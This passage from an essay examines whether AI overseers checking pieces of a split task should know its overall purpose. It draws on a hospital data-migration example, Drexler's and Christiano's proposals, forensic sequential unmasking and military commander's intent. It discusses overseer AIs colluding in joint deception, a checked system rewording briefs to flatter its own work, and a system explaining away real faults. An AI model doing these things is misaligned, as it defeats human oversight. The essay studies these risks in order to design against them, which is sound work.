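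In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that designers can prevent most collusion of this kind by arranging who knows what. He was writing about AI systems that answer questions, and he republished the argument with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He assumes that any of the systems might deceive its users, and looks for arrangements in which joint deception would fail. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can talk freely, deal with one another repeatedly and know that they are all in this position. It gets harder with many different systems, limited communication and one-off decisions, especially if a single honest participant is enough to expose the rest. It also gets harder when the systems lack shared knowledge of the circumstances that matter to their strategy.

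That last condition is the one affected by knowing the purpose of the whole task. To collude without a conversation, the builder of the filter and its overseer must each recognise the opportunity, expect the other to take it, and think the gain worth the risk of exposure. Knowing the purpose helps with all of this, because both then know what is at stake and can assume that the other knows too. Drexler adds that developers need not go out of their way to withhold such knowledge, since it is natural to train a system on the information relevant to its own task and leave out the general circumstances.

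Relying on ignorance to prevent collusion has three problems. First, ignorance is only one of Drexler's conditions, and he does not estimate how much it contributes. Fifty copies of one model lack variety however little each knows, and a laboratory worried about collusion would probably gain more by using different models. Second, ignorance is hard to maintain, since a capable system may guess the purpose from a file name or the subject of the code. Third, systems much cleverer than their designers might predict one another well enough to cooperate without a shared briefing, in which case withholding the purpose would achieve little.

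Drexler's design also depends on critics, any of which might expose a deception. A critic who doesn't know what the filter is for cannot point out that it hides the entries a human monitor would most want to read. So withholding the purpose limits the harm a dishonest overseer can do, but it also makes honest overseers less useful. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the laboratory thinks it is that its overseers are dishonest. Drexler leaves most of the judgement to a higher level, where humans choose the plan and competing AI systems point out its problems. Other specialised systems monitor budgets, milestones and compliance with regulations, which an overseer can mostly check against written criteria.

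### Knowledge that needs the whole

Wei Dai, who discussed these proposals with Christiano, pointed out that people have some knowledge they can use only when they see the whole task. He gave the example of a fluent speaker of French and English, who can translate a sentence but cannot write down the knowledge that makes this possible, and so cannot divide that knowledge among people who each see two words.

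Christiano accepted the point and proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway. Nobody would look at the entire sentence, and the translation would get worse. After enough splitting, the system might have no knowledge of French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He hoped that enough of these "impoverished" overseers could still reason their way to any level of ability, and could learn to get the missing knowledge safely from outside sources such as human translators.

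Christiano also had some evidence that splitting a task can preserve more than one would expect. In a game inspired by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, two debaters argue about what a picture shows, and the judge may look at only a single pixel. One debater says it's a cat because it has pointed ears. When challenged, he says two lines meet at about 60 degrees where the ear stands out from the background, and the argument continues down to a pixel the judge can check. Saunders reports that after three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily.

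Three rounds played by the theory's inventor are weak evidence, and pictures are a favourable case because any disagreement can be settled by looking at a single pixel. It's hard to say what could settle a disagreement over "will this script endanger patients?" An experienced emergency nurse who is told that the hospital is moving its records, and that staff must always be able to open them, may at once remember that unconscious patients arrive at night with no relatives to ask. She would never have thought to offer this as a criterion, and a question about log entries would not have reminded her of it. Knowing the purpose helps overseers like her recall what they already know.

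Even if each overseer knows enough about its piece, the work may not divide well. Saunders asks whether people who don't understand a textbook could solve one of its problems by splitting it among themselves, with 15 minutes each. Ought tried related experiments, including one where programmers took turns on mathematical puzzles and another where people judged arguments one step at a time. The researcher John Wentworth explains his doubts about the whole approach in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022). Somebody has to split the work, and doing that well often requires most of the understanding that the split was supposed to make unnecessary. Whoever divided the hospital's move into export, deletion and loading needed to see that deletion depends on loading, but the criteria didn't include that dependency.

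Christiano gives a more worrying example, in which a system decides what to do for a user by splitting the decision into "what does the user want?" and "what behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions look harmless, and honest overseers could approve both answers. Together, the answers produce a system that pushes as hard as it can towards an approximate description of what the user wants, even where that description is wrong. He concludes that a group can misbehave even when every member behaves well, and that the people who design the split must understand this danger in advance. Overseers who are told only their own piece therefore need someone exceptionally well informed above them.

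Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, doubted that low-bandwidth overseers would be competitive, and preferred to filter out strange inputs before an overseer reads them. To be competitive, a system trained under such overseers must perform about as well as one trained without them, or developers will choose the other one. This matters for Christiano's approach because, as Saunders describes it, the aim is to match the capability of a known AI method that lacks its safeguards. A system that lost the ability to speak French, for example, would fall short of that aim if the other method kept it. The objection matters much less for a hospital checking a single script that can destroy records, where a slower and more limited review may add a few days.

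## The case for telling part of the purpose, or telling it late

Instead of briefing every overseer or none, a principal can limit how far up the task each overseer sees, use fixed wording for the purpose, withhold the purpose until an overseer has given a first verdict, or brief only some overseers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, already uses a partial design in the automatic check that approves or blocks actions.

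### Two levels up

The U.S. Army's current rule is that "Soldiers two echelons down should easily remember and clearly understand the commander's intent." An *echelon* is one level of command, so a battalion has to understand what both its brigade and the division above that brigade want. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* quotes a similar rule from the Army's 1993 operations manual.

The Army does not explain why it chose two levels, but *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 monograph by Ryan, an Army major, suggests a reason. In its example, a task force has to break through an obstacle. One team will clear a gap, another will give supporting fire and a third will assault through the gap. If the clearing team is late, the supporting team can take over its job, and for that it only needs to know the plan of the task force, one level up. But if a large enemy force appears on the flank, or a way round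 the obstacle opens up, the plan no longer applies. The teams then need to know what the brigade, two levels up, wanted the task force to achieve.

Telling soldiers the intent of commanders more than two levels up would presumably add less. Each commander's intent has to fit within the intent two levels up, so the aims at the top should reach the bottom through a series of overlapping statements. Soldiers also have to remember what they hear. Dotterer complains that company commanders in training gave such long statements of intent that nobody could distinguish the intent from the plan.

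Under this rule, the overseer of the hospital's deletion script learns why the hospital is clearing its old servers and that emergency staff must be able to open any record throughout the move. That is enough to catch the fault, but only because the hospital has split its task into so few levels. If the hospital split the script as well, one overseer might check only the function that decides when deletion starts. Clearing the old servers is two levels above that function, so this overseer would never learn why the deletions should wait. The office task that Ritchie and colleagues mapped had up to ten levels, so an overseer at the tenth level would see only two of the nine goals above.

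### One statement, copied word for word

When a task has many levels, the two-levels rule works only if everyone in between passes on the important part of the purpose. The hospital starts with "Emergency staff can open any record throughout the move". Someone one level down shortens this to "Staff can open every record after the move", and someone below that writes "No record may be lost". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the deletion script satisfies the last one because every record still exists in the export file. If each rewording has a 95% chance of keeping the words "throughout the move", the chance that they remain after nine rewordings is only 63%.

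The hospital can avoid this by writing one statement of the purpose and sending every overseer an exact copy. This also protects against deliberate rewording. The AI system that writes the briefs may be the one whose work the overseers are checking, and if it can reword the purpose, it can make its own work look better. A program can easily check that each overseer received the hospital's exact words.

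A fixed statement has drawbacks too. If the hospital forgets to mention its outpatient clinics, every overseer will overlook them. And if the supplier of the new system postpones the launch by a week, the statement will be out of date until the hospital issues another.

The larger drawback is that nobody explains what the purpose means for each subtask. Armies want each commander to restate the higher purpose because a supply officer would not know from "break up Johnston's army" what to worry about. An overseer who checks how the script formats its log would have to work out alone how the format affects emergency staff, and may reasonably conclude that it doesn't. The hospital could let intermediate parties add a note about the subtask below the fixed text, clearly marked as theirs. Overseers could then compare the note with the original, although a misleading note might still sway them.

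### Verdict first, purpose second

A principal can also wait to tell overseers the whole purpose until each has judged the piece against its criteria and recorded a verdict. The overseer then reads the purpose and records any change to the verdict, with the reason. Forensic scientists developed a procedure like this, called *sequential unmasking*, because they worried that background information was distorting their findings.

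In 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man, and several other experts confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this mistake to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested, unannounced, at some point in the following year. A colleague gave each expert a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. The colleague then asked the expert to ignore this background and judge only the prints. Three experts called their pair a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and one still called it a match.

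Five people is a tiny sample. Nobody gave these experts their old prints again without the story, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. The story also came close to telling them the answer, which a statement of purpose doesn't normally do.

Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, gave 17 analysts the DNA data from a real criminal case without the background. The original laboratory had concluded that it could not exclude the suspect. According to Your Expert Witness' *Fallible DNA evidence can mean prison or freedom*, only one analyst agreed, while four found the data inconclusive and 12 excluded him. The background may have swayed the original laboratory, but the 17 analysts had no background and still disagreed with one another, so some of the disagreement must have another cause.

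Thompson (2018), *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science*, reports a larger experiment that compared judgements with and without context. Forty-six bloodstain examiners from five countries each looked at 12 patterns and weighed a correct explanation against a plausible wrong one. Other scientific findings and details of the investigation influenced their judgements, but a colleague's reported opinion did not. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, an experiment from August 2025, participants thought a face looked more like a criminal's if they had read that the person had committed similar crimes, even though the researchers had assigned those histories at random.

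*Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford, Gilder and colleagues, 2008) proposes that DNA analysts see the suspect's profile last. The analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample alone, and records which genetic variants it contains, how many people contributed to it, how likely it is that the test missed something, and which variants would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim, and calculates how common the remaining possible contributors are in the population. By the time the analyst sees the suspect's profile, the standard for a match is written down, so the analyst cannot quietly adjust it to fit the suspect.

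This version let analysts change their first interpretation freely as long as they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a change does not show that it was free of bias. They also wanted analysts to record their confidence and laboratories to limit later changes. For example, a laboratory might allow additions but no deletions, or send any reversal of a confident judgement to another examiner for blind review. Laboratories had little concrete guidance on using an expanded form of this procedure until researchers produced a worksheet-style aid, summarised in CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025).

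At the hospital, the overseer of the deletion script would check the two criteria and record a confident approval. After reading the purpose, the overseer would add, "Hold this. Nothing makes the deletions wait until the new system is live." The hospital would catch the fault and still have a verdict on the criteria, recorded before the purpose could influence it. It would also have a list of every verdict that the purpose changed, and after a few hundred pieces of work it could count how many of those changes were right.

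But the hospital should not copy every forensic rule. What a suspect has done doesn't affect whether two fingerprints come from the same finger, but what the hospital needs does affect whether a script is safe to run. A ban on reversing confident verdicts would have prevented the reversal that saved the patients' records. The rule that allows additions but no deletions suits the hospital better, since overseers could use the purpose to object but not to excuse a failed criterion.

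The weakness of this design is that people tend to defend what they have just said. An overseer who has approved the script may read the purpose while looking for reasons to keep the approval. The hospital could give the second stage to a different person, or to a fresh run of an AI model, but it would then need two overseers. And if knowing the purpose does make overseers easier to mislead, the delay protects only the first verdict.

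### What examiners said against it

Sequential unmasking met resistance. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, agreed that a suspect's profile should not influence the analyst, but replied that nobody knew how often it did, so laboratories that adopted the procedure would not know whether it had helped.

Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, reviewed the studies Krane and colleagues had cited. Several had tested students. A 1989 study of 180 mental health experts found no significant bias, and a 2007 study of 48 forensic science students found no effect of context. Even in the fingerprint experiments, the context mostly pushed experts away from declaring a match. Ostrum wanted more research before any remedy, because a hasty one might cause worse problems than the bias.

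Krane and colleagues conceded part of this. In a second fingerprint experiment, experts had abandoned 5 of 24 earlier matches but only 1 of 24 earlier exclusions, though Krane and colleagues thought even one was too many. They also defended a 1984 handwriting study whose 12 "students" turned out to include four examiners already qualified to testify in court. Of the six people given biasing information, four wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the forged cheques, while all six people not given it were right. However, the groups also differed in that the first had samples from only one suspect to compare and the second had samples from three. Krane and colleagues argued that laboratories should act anyway, since the procedure cost almost nothing.

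The hospital is better placed to answer Wells than a crime laboratory is, because it soon finds out when a doctor cannot open a record. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) points out that nobody knows how many innocent people courts convict, so forensic errors often stay hidden.

Other objections were practical. Some laboratory staff need the background to decide which samples to collect, or to allow for a sample's age and storage. Thompson and his team interviewed 56 laboratory directors and section heads at 11 agencies around the world, and found some laboratories successfully using methods that others had dismissed as impractical. In some disciplines the work went faster because examiners spent less time on irrelevant details. A survey answered by 174 of 488 members of an American association of laboratory directors suggested that most laboratories had still not adopted such procedures.

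### Informed overseers where pieces join

Some crime laboratories divide the roles instead. A case manager knows the whole case and decides what to test, while examiners receive only the information they need for each test. A principal could similarly tell the purpose only to the few overseers who work where subtasks are combined.

Dror gives a reason for this that also applies to adding up verdicts. Suppose a DNA analyst is nudged towards a match by hearing that a witness has identified the suspect. The jury then hears from both and unknowingly counts the witness twice. Similarly, ten objections that all stem from one alarming sentence in the statement of purpose could pass for ten separate problems. Blind overseers report only on their pieces, and the informed overseer above them takes the purpose into account once.

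At the hospital, the informed overseer would compare the deletion and launch schedules and find the two-day gap, which nobody could see from the script alone. The arrangement also needs few informed overseers. If fifty pieces are joined in groups of five, there are ten joins at the first level, two at the second and one at the top, so the hospital would tell 13 overseers the purpose and leave the other 50 uninformed.

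This approach depends on somebody knowing which subtasks affect each other. The hospital might group deletion with export, since both concern the old system, and put the launch in another group. Only an overseer near the top would then compare deletion with the launch, and that overseer has many other things to compare. Other faults lie within a single subtask. If the new system logs users out after two minutes, it may pass every security test, but a doctor will still lose the record halfway through treating someone. An overseer who hasn't been told the purpose has no reason to object, and the informed overseer above may see only an approval.

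That approval can sway the informed overseer. In April 2024, an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling jurors that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew those conclusions. An informed overseer should therefore examine a join before reading the subtask overseers' verdicts. Information can also leak from the informed overseer to the uninformed ones. Krane and colleagues worried that case managers would let details slip to analysts, and suggested an information firewall between them.

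### Where the positions part

The choice among all these arrangements, including telling everyone and telling no one, turns on three questions.

1. Does knowing the purpose improve an overseer's judgement? If overseers rarely notice anything new when they know it, the hospital would do better to spend its time on the criteria.
2. Does knowing the purpose make overseers easier to mislead? If it does, there is more to gain from fixing the wording, delaying the purpose or keeping most overseers blind.
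3. What does it cost at scale? A statement that takes one overseer a minute to read may also bring extra objections and second verdicts, and the hospital has to pay for these on every piece.

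## What wars and training exercises show about the two kinds of order

Military history offers limited evidence on whether knowing the purpose improves judgement, even though armies have fought under both kinds of order for centuries. Two armies with different styles of command usually also differ in training, numbers and equipment, and a general who explains his orders may be a better general in other ways. Two workplaces in the American atomic bomb project are also worth examining, because in one of them a manager changed what the same staff knew.

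### Two Prussian victories

Frederick the Great beat the Austrians at Leuthen in December 1757 by telling his commanders exactly what to do. According to the Combat Studies Institute's *Studies in Battle Command*, a collection by teachers at the U.S. Army's staff college, he told his officers beforehand that he had "no need to explain my conduct", but also that they would be fighting for their homes and families and that if they lost, everything was lost. He used part of his force to threaten the northern end of the Austrian line, where the Austrians sent their reserves, and marched his main body south behind low hills. Then he rode along his own line telling each commander what he required, and even warned two ensigns who would lead the first attack not to march too fast. The Prussians, outnumbered about two to one, broke the southern end of the Austrian line.

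Frederick could command like this because he could see the whole Austrian army from one hill and reach his commanders on horseback. His troops had also practised on those same fields in peacetime, and his opponent had guessed wrong about where the attack would come, so we can't tell whether explaining the plan would have made any difference. Nobody needs to split a task among fifty overseers when one person can see all of it, as Frederick could.

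Moltke had no such hill in August 1870, when Prussia and its allies invaded France with several widely separated armies. He meant to bring two of them together against the French near the river Saar. On 6 August, before they were ready, a division commander, Georg von Kameke, decided that the French were abandoning the heights at Spicheren and attacked on his own authority. An entire French corps was still there. Other Prussian commanders heard the guns and marched to help without waiting for orders, and by nightfall the French were withdrawing. The Prussians won but lost more men than the French, and the unplanned battle spoiled Moltke's plan for a larger one.

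The habit of acting on the purpose both started this battle and rescued it. Kameke knew that the campaign was meant to find and beat the French army, but he was wrong about how many French soldiers were on the ridge. Knowing the purpose doesn't correct a mistake like that, and may make people quicker to act on it.

### Lebanon in 2006

Israel fought Hezbollah in Lebanon for 34 days in the summer of 2006 and failed to win a clear victory. The Winograd Commission (2008), which the Israeli government appointed to investigate, found that the army had raided places instead of capturing them, and that neither soldiers nor commanders understood why they should risk their lives to raid somewhere they would soon leave (quoted in The Washington Times, 2008).

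It looks as if soldiers didn't know the purpose because nobody above them had settled on one, which makes this a weaker argument for explaining orders than it first seems. The Jerusalem Post's *Soldiers fought bravely, in cause of a 'mistaken conception'* reports the commission's conclusion that the high command persistently failed to produce a strategy and left field commanders without clear orders. According to Stoil, in *A case of ad hoc management*, the army also had no practised, up-to-date operational plan, and the commission thought this had seriously damaged the readiness of staffs and troops.

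The last operation of the war did have a clear aim, but that could not make up for bad planning and very little time. According to Stoil's *Winograd IDF plans were anything but best laid*, the cabinet wanted the army to take control of a strip of land along the border. The Forward's *Winograd Report Uncovers Diplomatic Breakdown* reports that 33 Israeli soldiers died in the ground attack, which took up the last 60 hours of the war and achieved no significant military goal.

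Some officers may have received an explanation they couldn't use. A contributor to The Cove, an Australian Army website, was studying at the time under Shimon Naveh, the theorist behind Systemic Operational Design. He recalls that the approach's abstract prose had spread into written orders and plans across the Israeli army, and that Naveh called officers who struggled with the concepts idiots. A general who states a purpose in this style may believe he has explained it, which is arguably worse than knowing he hasn't. The army had also spent years policing Palestinian areas, where troops rarely followed through on an attack, and the commission thought they had kept this habit in Lebanon.

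So Lebanon is weak evidence about withholding a purpose, because there was hardly one to withhold. It does suggest checking that the purpose is settled before briefing any overseers. If the hospital's managers have never chosen between moving quickly and keeping every record open, a statement of purpose will only pass their indecision on to fifty more people.

### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia and Ukraine both inherited the Soviet way of running an army, in which officers decided nearly everything. An assessment of the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion, carried by The Republic of Agora (2022), describes Russian forces as "culturally averse" to giving those who execute orders the context they need to exercise judgement. It says this is one reason Russian forces are easy to deceive. That makes sense, since a gunner given only coordinates can hardly notice that the target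 is odd. But the assessment also blames two other problems: the Russians were slow to combine information from different sources, and they rewarded dishonest reporting. Spotting a decoy does little good if the soldier's superior has already reported destroying it.

The Kyiv Independent reports that while General Oleksandr Syrskyi was commander-in-chief, Ukrainian generals often spent time on orders about one position or one platoon. It attributes this to the frequent lack of a properly responsible commander between the brigades and the General Staff. A general who has nobody at that level to delegate to may end up micromanaging, regardless of his views on command.

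Ukrainians disagree about how far their army has adopted mission command. In an essay summarised by The Odessa Journal, a commander of the Azov unit known as "Redis" argues that it already has, and that this is one reason Russia will lose. In ArmyInform's *A Commander does not need a detailed order* (2025), Ukraine's chief sergeant supports the philosophy but thinks it needs time, education, better-developed sergeants and a new type of officer to become established. The chief sergeant is probably the better witness, because he was admitting a weakness in his own army, while Redis was arguing that Ukraine would win.

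The new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, is changing many things at once. He wants combat-tested sergeants to have real authority, according to *Ukraine's new top commander is pushing to unwind a Soviet-inherited command model* (Mukhina, 2026). In *Ukraine's military leadership shake-up* (Mukhina, 2026), the front-line officer Yurii Butusov sees fewer reports, two new regional commands and a chief who is starting to share power, though he thinks gaps remain. In December, the General Staff launched a review in which subordinates rate their commanders anonymously, and commanders who fall short get extra training, according to *Ukraine's army admits many officers learned to command only at war* (Mukhina, 2026). If Ukrainian units do better in 2027, nobody will be able to tell how much of the improvement came from explaining orders.

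### Oak Ridge, where nobody told the operators

The Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, told its workers only what they needed to know and forbade them to discuss their jobs with anyone except designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. At a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, machines called calutrons separated the rare kind of uranium that can fuel a bomb from the common kind. Young women, many just out of high school, sat at control panels and adjusted knobs to get as much of the rare kind as possible. At the University of California, Berkeley, where the physicist Ernest Lawrence had developed the calutron, only people with doctorates could operate one.

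The operators were given a false purpose. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge, recalled in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* (2025) that one cover story had them making a gasoline catalyst to extend the range of bombers. According to Nichols, Lawrence's scientists would work out how to run each new unit and then hand it over to the women. When Nichols noticed that the women were outproducing the scientists, Lawrence said his people weren't trying. Nichols told him to make them try, but the women still produced more. Nichols thought this was because they were "trained like soldiers", while the scientists couldn't resist investigating every flicker of a dial.

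The story includes no output figures. The Tennessee Encyclopedia also places the losing team in Berkeley, whereas Nichols seems to describe scientists working at the plant. Theodore Rockwell, an engineer at Oak Ridge, offers some independent support. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"* (2007), he remembers scientists trying to improve an operator's settings and making the output worse, so that she had to fix it.

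Even if the women did win, the contest compared people who had drilled on the controls with people who understood the physics behind them. The scientists also knew about the bomb, but that seems unlikely to have made them fiddle with the dials. The story does show that people can do a narrow job extremely well without knowing its real purpose, if they have a clear measure of success and plenty of practice.

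According to the Department of Energy, the operators also alerted their supervisors when something went wrong, while the scientists tried to work out the cause. The operators were doing part of an overseer's job, watching for anything unusual and passing it up to somebody who knew more, much as a blind overseer would under a rule to hold anything surprising. The rule works well when the trouble shows up in something the overseer can see, such as a reading on a dial.

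Rockwell tells another story, in which knowing the purpose had a worse effect. Workers once carried a large steel plate too near one of the plant's giant magnets, and it flew over and pinned a man. His colleagues begged their boss to shut the magnet down. The boss answered that the war was killing 300 people an hour and that restoring production would take days, so they would have to prise the man off with timber. They did, and luckily he wasn't badly hurt. The boss may or may not have known about the bomb, but believing that the work would shorten the war was enough for him to overrule an obvious safety measure. A principal who tells overseers about an urgent purpose should expect some of them to reason the same way when work fails a criterion.

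### Los Alamos, where Feynman told them

At Los Alamos in New Mexico, where the project designed the bomb, a group of soldiers with technical training ran IBM punched-card machines to simulate how explosives would crush the bomb's core. They carried the deck of cards for each simulation from machine to machine, and one full circuit of about a dozen operations moved the simulation forward by one time step.

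In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman recalled that nobody had told the men in the computing group what the numbers meant. When he took over the group, he got special permission to give them a lecture about the bomb, and he described the result as a "complete transformation". They worked at night without supervision, improved the procedure and invented several of the programs the group used. By his account, they finished three problems in the nine months before the lecture and nine in the three months after it.

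Readers can check these figures against two later histories from the laboratory: Archer (2021), *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, and Lewis (2021), *Trinity by the Numbers*.

| Account | Earlier output | Later output | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in nine months | 9 problems in three months | 9 times |
| Archer | Fewer than one a month | 12 problems from April to July 1945 | More than 3 times |
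| Lewis | 8 problems by the end of 1944, from machines that arrived in April | 17 problems in 1945 | About 1.6 times |

Lewis's figures understate the change, because the 17 problems include those from early 1945 and from the months after the war ended. But Feynman's count of three problems conflicts with the eight finished by the end of 1944. If we combine the two histories, the group finished at least eight problems in the twelve months before April 1945 and 12 in the four months after. The group therefore worked between three and four and a half times as fast, which is still a very large speed-up.

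It is unclear how much of the rise in output came from the lecture, and the lecture's date is also uncertain. Archer puts it "probably in April 1945", after a month in which the group had completed nothing. If he inferred the date from the output, we can't use the timing as evidence that the lecture raised the output. Besides, almost anything a manager does after a month with no results will seem to work.

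Other things changed around the same time:

- Feynman replaced Stanley Frankel in January 1945. Frankel had become so fascinated by the machines that, by Feynman's account, he had stopped supervising anybody. Lewis adds that he reportedly got on badly with the soldiers.
- Feynman was acting head of the whole group in April and May 1945, while its leader was in hospital with a broken leg.
- New multiplying machines had come into use in November 1944. They could multiply three numbers at once, and two of them could divide, which the old ones couldn't.
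- The first test of the bomb was due in July, so everyone had a deadline.

The biggest improvement probably came when the group began to run two or three problems at once, with a different colour of card for each, so that machines no longer stood idle while one deck went round. Archer calls this a major part of the speed-up. Lewis says the soldiers thought of it after learning the purpose of their work. An account published by OSTI, the U.S. government's archive of energy research, credits Feynman, who himself said only that "we figured a way". The lecture deserves much of the credit if the soldiers thought of the method because they understood their work, but if Feynman thought of it, better management mattered more than knowing the purpose.

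Upstairs in the same building, a team of mostly women did calculations by hand. Lewis notes that nobody gave them the same explanation, so they were almost a control group. But they worked on many kinds of short problems, so there is no simple count of their output over the same months to compare with the soldiers'. Several were also married to scientists on the project and may have guessed the purpose of the work.

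The soldiers were also unusually clever. According to Archer, their detachment averaged 133 on the Army's general classification test, the highest of any unit in the Army. Clever people have a lot of room to improve when they are given dull work and not told its purpose.

An episode shortly before the bomb test bears directly on oversight. The laboratory urgently needed one result, and the group agreed to run only that problem. Feynman was away for three days because his wife had died. When he returned, white, blue and yellow cards were going round, and he began to object that the group was supposed to be running only one problem. They told him, "Get out, get out, get out," and promised to explain later.

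They were running only one problem. They had noticed that a mistake on one card affected only its neighbours at first, then spread by about one card in each direction with every cycle. So when they found a mistake in an earlier cycle, they kept the main deck of fifty cards running and recalculated about ten cards around the error in a smaller, faster deck. Once the small deck caught up, they put the corrected cards into the main one. Feynman walked in when they had found an error in the small deck and started an even smaller one.

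Feynman knew the purpose of the work better than anyone else in the room, but he nearly stopped what would get it done on time because his picture of the work was out of date. An overseer who knows the purpose of a task can raise a false alarm for the same reason. The quickest remedy is to let the worker explain, although a system that seeks approval could use that chance to explain away a real fault.

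### Rules without reasons

Feynman also argued for telling people more at Oak Ridge, this time about safety. The physicist Emilio Segrè had gone there to correct the plant's measurements and saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

As Feynman tells it, the Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold enough to be dangerous. It didn't know that water slows neutrons down and makes them far more effective, so a solution can start a deadly reaction with perhaps a hundredth as much uranium. The workers couldn't have known either, because nobody had told them how a bomb works. When Feynman inspected the plant, he found large stacks of boxes in two rooms, on opposite sides of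 the same wall, which Segrè had missed. Each stack might look acceptable to someone who checked only that room.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the plant rules and leave out the physics. Feynman replied that people could not obey rules unless they understood how the thing worked, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

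This is the best case in the atomic project for informed overseers, because the danger was real and the rules had missed it. Our only source is Feynman, a famous storyteller and the hero of the story. Knowing that water slows neutrons and that a wall doesn't stop them made the plant safer. An engineer could use both facts without being told what the uranium was for, so the case isn't quite about purpose. The hospital might similarly tell the overseer of the deletion script that doctors cannot open export files. The overseer would then have a good chance of seeing the problem, even without a statement about the emergency department. Sometimes overseers are missing a fact about how things work, and a principal who gives them only an inspiring purpose doesn't supply it.

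The explanation didn't prevent every mistake. When Feynman returned a few months later, two engineers took him quickly through the blueprints of a plant designed so that no single stuck valve could cause an accident. He couldn't read the drawings and was too embarrassed to ask what a common symbol meant, so he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, expecting them to say it was a window. They traced the pipes through the plans and told him he had found a real problem. They had missed it even though they knew exactly why stuck valves mattered.

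### Who chooses the examples

Training should provide better evidence than war because an army can run the same exercise many times, but only if the army practises what its manuals recommend. Lieutenant General Robert Brown, who commanded the U.S. Army's Combined Arms Center, wrote in his foreword to Finney and Klug's *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (2016) that American leaders had used mission command consistently in combat for more than a decade. He found its use in training and at home bases "less apparent", and mentioned persistent accounts, "whether myth or reality", of heavy centralisation and an endless stream of guidance. Finney and Klug also saw signs that the Army as a whole did not fully understand or practise mission command four years after adopting it as doctrine.

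That makes the two styles harder to compare, since a unit's official style may not be its real one. A battalion that trains under "mission command" may in practice be following detailed orders with a paragraph of intent added. Dotterer complained about company commanders whose statements of intent were too long to tell apart from the plan, which suggests the same problem.

Brown's foreword also includes a diagram of the commander's intent, drawn as an area with the commander's own preferred solution at its centre. A subordinate's plan can be some distance from the centre and still fall inside the area, and the commander accepts that distance as a risk. A plan that falls outside needs correcting. To judge mission command, one would need to know how often plans fall outside, and whether a clearer statement of purpose makes that rarer. Brown offers no figures on either. His stated aim for the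 book is to use recent examples "to highlight the effectiveness of mission command", and editors with that aim have little reason to look for cases where a subordinate understood the purpose and made things worse.

Official histories have the same bias on a larger scale, because armies tend to copy methods from campaigns they admire. But victory is a poor guide to method. The German army developed mission command further than any other and lost both world wars. Few people blame those defeats on explaining orders, since Germany's enemies had far more people and factories. Victories can have other causes too, so a list of German victories can't show that explaining orders wins battles.

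No one assigned these methods at random, either. Commanders explain more to subordinates they trust, and they trust those who are already good, so explained orders would be associated with good results even if the explanations had no effect. Mission command also comes with years of training, and the effects of that training are just as hard to separate from those of the explanations.

Historical cases are better at refuting sweeping claims than at measuring how often an overseer who knows the purpose will catch something that one who doesn't would miss. The calutron operators show that people can do good work without knowing its real purpose, and Kameke's case shows that knowing the purpose doesn't always keep them out of trouble. To measure the difference, somebody has to give many people the same orders, surprise them all in the same way and count what they do. The researcher Lawrence Shattuck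 did roughly this to test whether company commanders would act as their own battalion commanders intended.

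## Experiments on commander's intent and what they imply for overseers

Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, ran his exercise with four active-duty battalions: two tank, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent, and pass it to four company commanders. The company commanders then had a week to write their orders and brief them back to him. They thought they were only practising writing orders.

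Shattuck then surprised each battalion with two situation reports. In one, something kept the companies from completing their own missions, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough guidance for both situations. Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and he judged whether their answers matched his intent.

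This produced 32 decisions, and the battalion commanders judged that 17 of them (53%) matched. Shattuck thought six of these 17 judgments were too generous. In three cases, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right answer by accident. In the other three, the company commander's decision differed substantially from the one his superior expected, but the superior accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 of the 32 decisions (34%) matched.

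That may be too strict. Mission command is supposed to let subordinates find their own way to serve the intent, so a different decision isn't necessarily a wrong one. Restoring those three and leaving out only the accidents gives 14 of 32, or 44%. The sample is also small. The 32 decisions came from only 16 company commanders under four superiors, and even if all the decisions were independent, 34% would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 52%.

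The company commanders who succeeded first worked out where their own and the enemy's forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally didn't refer to the intent. Shattuck also found several other faults in their reasoning, and overseers could make similar mistakes.

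| How company commanders went wrong | A similar mistake by the overseer of the hospital's deletion script |
|---|---|
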